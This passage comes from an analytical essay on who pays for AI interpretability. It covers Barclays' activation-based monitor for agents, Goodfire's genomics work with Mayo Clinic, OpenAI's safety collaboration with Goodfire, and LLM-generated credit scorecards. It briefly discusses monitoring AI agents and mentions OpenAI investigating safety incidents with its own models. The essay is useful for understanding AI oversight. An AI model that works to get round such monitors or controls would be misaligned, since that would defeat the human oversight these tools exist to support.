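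Barclays has supported general research here, since the method would also work for an agent in a hospital or a software company. But it contributed mostly its analysts' time. The models came from OpenAI and Google, the training data came from Nvidia, and the autoencoders were free to download. The analysts also needed models whose weights are public. A bank that uses Claude through an API receives only text, so it could not build this monitor, which needs the model's activations.

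### Goodfire's customers

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is the best place to look for customers who pay for such methods. One of its job advertisements lists Mayo Clinic, the Arc Institute (a biological research organization) and Rakuten (a Japanese internet company) as customers.

The project with Mayo Clinic aims to identify which genetic variants cause disease. Doctors often find a variant in a patient's DNA that nobody has classified, which can leave a family without a diagnosis for years. In Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions*, researchers ran Evo 2, a large model trained on DNA from across the tree of life, on the normal and altered sequences. They then trained a small classifier to predict whether a variant causes disease from the difference in Evo 2's internal representations. Other classifiers estimated which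 known features of the sequence the variant disrupts, such as the places where a cell cuts and joins its genetic messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then turned the results into a written explanation.

The disease classifier had an AUC of 0.997 on 839,000 variants whose effects were already known, but the roughly 2 million uncertain variants in the database may be much harder to classify. The explanations scored 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 when Claude had only basic information about the variant, but another language model did the scoring. Goodfire calls the explanations hypotheses that need expert review. The classifiers can only find mechanisms that biologists already know.

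Goodfire has also worked with Prima Mente, whose model detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire found that the model relied partly on how the DNA had broken up, and used this to build a simpler classifier that people can understand. The simpler classifier generalised better to patients from a separate study than previously reported types of biomarker did. If other researchers confirm this, it would be a good example of frontier methods producing an interpretable model, the reverse of the direction strategic niche management would lead one to expect.

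These customers seem to support general methods. The Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* uses a sparse autoencoder, the same tool that Barclays applied to language models. It is less clear how much these customers pay, because Goodfire has not published its prices. It also discloses that Mayo Clinic has a financial interest in the technology, so some of the money could eventually go to the hospital.

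Biologists also have a different motive from lenders. A bank can use SHAP to satisfy a regulator, but a biologist who wants to discover how a disease works gets very little from a log or a human signature. This makes biologists' demand more durable, but it comes from science and would exist without any law on explaining medical decisions.

Frontier laboratories may be even better customers. On November 17, 2026, OpenAI announced that outside researchers, including some from Goodfire, would work inside the company to study models' internal computation during training and look for problems that ordinary monitoring misses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report from The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several AI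 developers. OpenAI's interest reportedly grew while it was investigating safety incidents involving its own models.

Goodfire also does language-model research that has no obvious customer. In October its researcher Nick Cammarata estimated, from early checks of a model with 32 billion parameters, that about 90% of neurons have one main function when their output is positive and another when it is negative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, thinks the work is valuable but partly overstated, because earlier and much lower estimates measured something different. If Cammarata is right, a bank could one day interpret many neurons directly, without an autoencoder.

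### Language models that write scorecards

General-purpose models can also help build the readable models that the protected sectors already use. After Claude Haiku did so badly at judging borrowers directly, Butler and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services, gave it a different job:

1. Haiku looks at some past applicants and writes ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is using more than 40% of their available credit.

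2. It answers the questions for every applicant in the training data.

3. A logistic regression learns a weight for each question.

4. Haiku sees which applicants the regression got wrong and which questions helped. It keeps the useful questions and replaces the rest.

5. The process repeats, and the new questions survive only if they improve the results.

This raised accuracy on the credit data from 65.3%, with the first set of questions, to 69.0%. Each test had only 100 applicants, so that improvement could easily be due to chance. The gap between 69.0% and Haiku's 50.7% is much too large to be due to chance.

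A lender could give a refused applicant reasons straight from the weights. Using more than 40% of one's credit had a weight of 0.65, and having fewer than 15 accounts in good standing had a weight of 0.54. Assuming both raise the risk, as the wording suggests, someone with both problems has odds of default about 3.3 times as high (e^1.19) as an otherwise identical person with neither. The lender would need to reword some of this for a letter, because one question refers to "illegal-trade activity", which apparently means late payments.

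Butler and colleagues did not compare their model with an ordinary logistic regression on the original columns, so it is unclear whether Haiku improved on what a lender could do without it. Models trained on the full FICO dataset are typically right a little over 70% of the time. The final questions about borrowers are simple thresholds that a spreadsheet could apply, so a lender could use Haiku only to write the questions, which would remove any risk of it misreading an applicant's record.

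The method is more promising for text. A language model could check whether an applicant's covering letter mentions a new job, and the regression could include the answer in the score. The lender could see how much each answer affected the score, but would have to trust the model's reading of each letter. Guide Labs' concepts have the same weakness.

This is the clearest link yet between interpretable models and progress at the frontier, because scorecards can improve when language models get better at proposing and answering questions. Ten rounds of the process took about 5,000 calls to Haiku, which probably cost less than $10. But it would be hard to fund interpretability research with sales that small, and nothing a lender learns this way helps anyone understand Haiku.

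### Can explanation be a commercial advantage?

Amodei's 2025 essay gives the best reason to expect the protected sectors to pay for frontier interpretability. Besides the legal barrier he saw in mortgage lending, he argued that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes work because nobody can set firm limits on what a model will do. He also told competitors to invest in interpretability if they didn't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage from it. If he is right, AI companies competing for banks and hospitals as customers would fund research that also makes AI safer.

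His legal example is overstated, because American lenders can use any model as long as they can find accurate reasons for a refusal. Since he wrote the essay, buyers in all three sectors have adopted language models anyway, mostly by keeping them away from final decisions about individuals. As a result, neither the buyers nor the laboratories have to explain what happens inside the models.

Anthropic doesn't seem to sell what Amodei described. The launch announcement for its finance product offered links to sources, not an explanation of the model's internal features behind an answer, and no frontier laboratory appears to charge for one. One possible reason is that the methods aren't reliable enough. Access to activations could also help competitors copy a model, and a laboratory might worry that a bank would use a faulty explanation in court. Amodei's target was for interpretability to reliably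 detect most problems with models by 2027, so it is too early to say that the strategy has failed. But a tool that finds dangerous flaws in a model is a different product from one that explains loan refusals, and laboratories would want the first even without demand from banks.

The essay's argument about science has held up better. Amodei pointed out that AI can predict patterns in DNA that people don't understand, and that interpretability could reveal what the models have learned. Goodfire's work with Mayo Clinic is an early attempt to do this. Anthropic invested only $1 million in Goodfire, according to IT之家.

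The evidence mostly suggests that general-purpose models are eroding the market for AI that explains its decisions. Buyers accept citations, logs and testing instead, and regulators increasingly allow this. When a decision must be explained, the cheapest method is still to run a conventional model with SHAP alongside the language model. Customers who do pay for frontier interpretability want scientific discoveries or safer training.

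Agents could change this. A bank can explain a refusal afterwards, but it can't always recover a payment that an agent has sent, and nobody can carefully approve thousands of actions a day. Banks would have their own reasons to look inside a model before it acts, and Barclays' research suggests that at least one is interested. They would probably try cheaper controls first, such as spending limits, blocked tools and a second model that reads the agent's plans. If those weren't enough, banks might demand access to activations in their contracts with the laboratories, or choose open models that already allow it. No bank seems to have made such a demand publicly.
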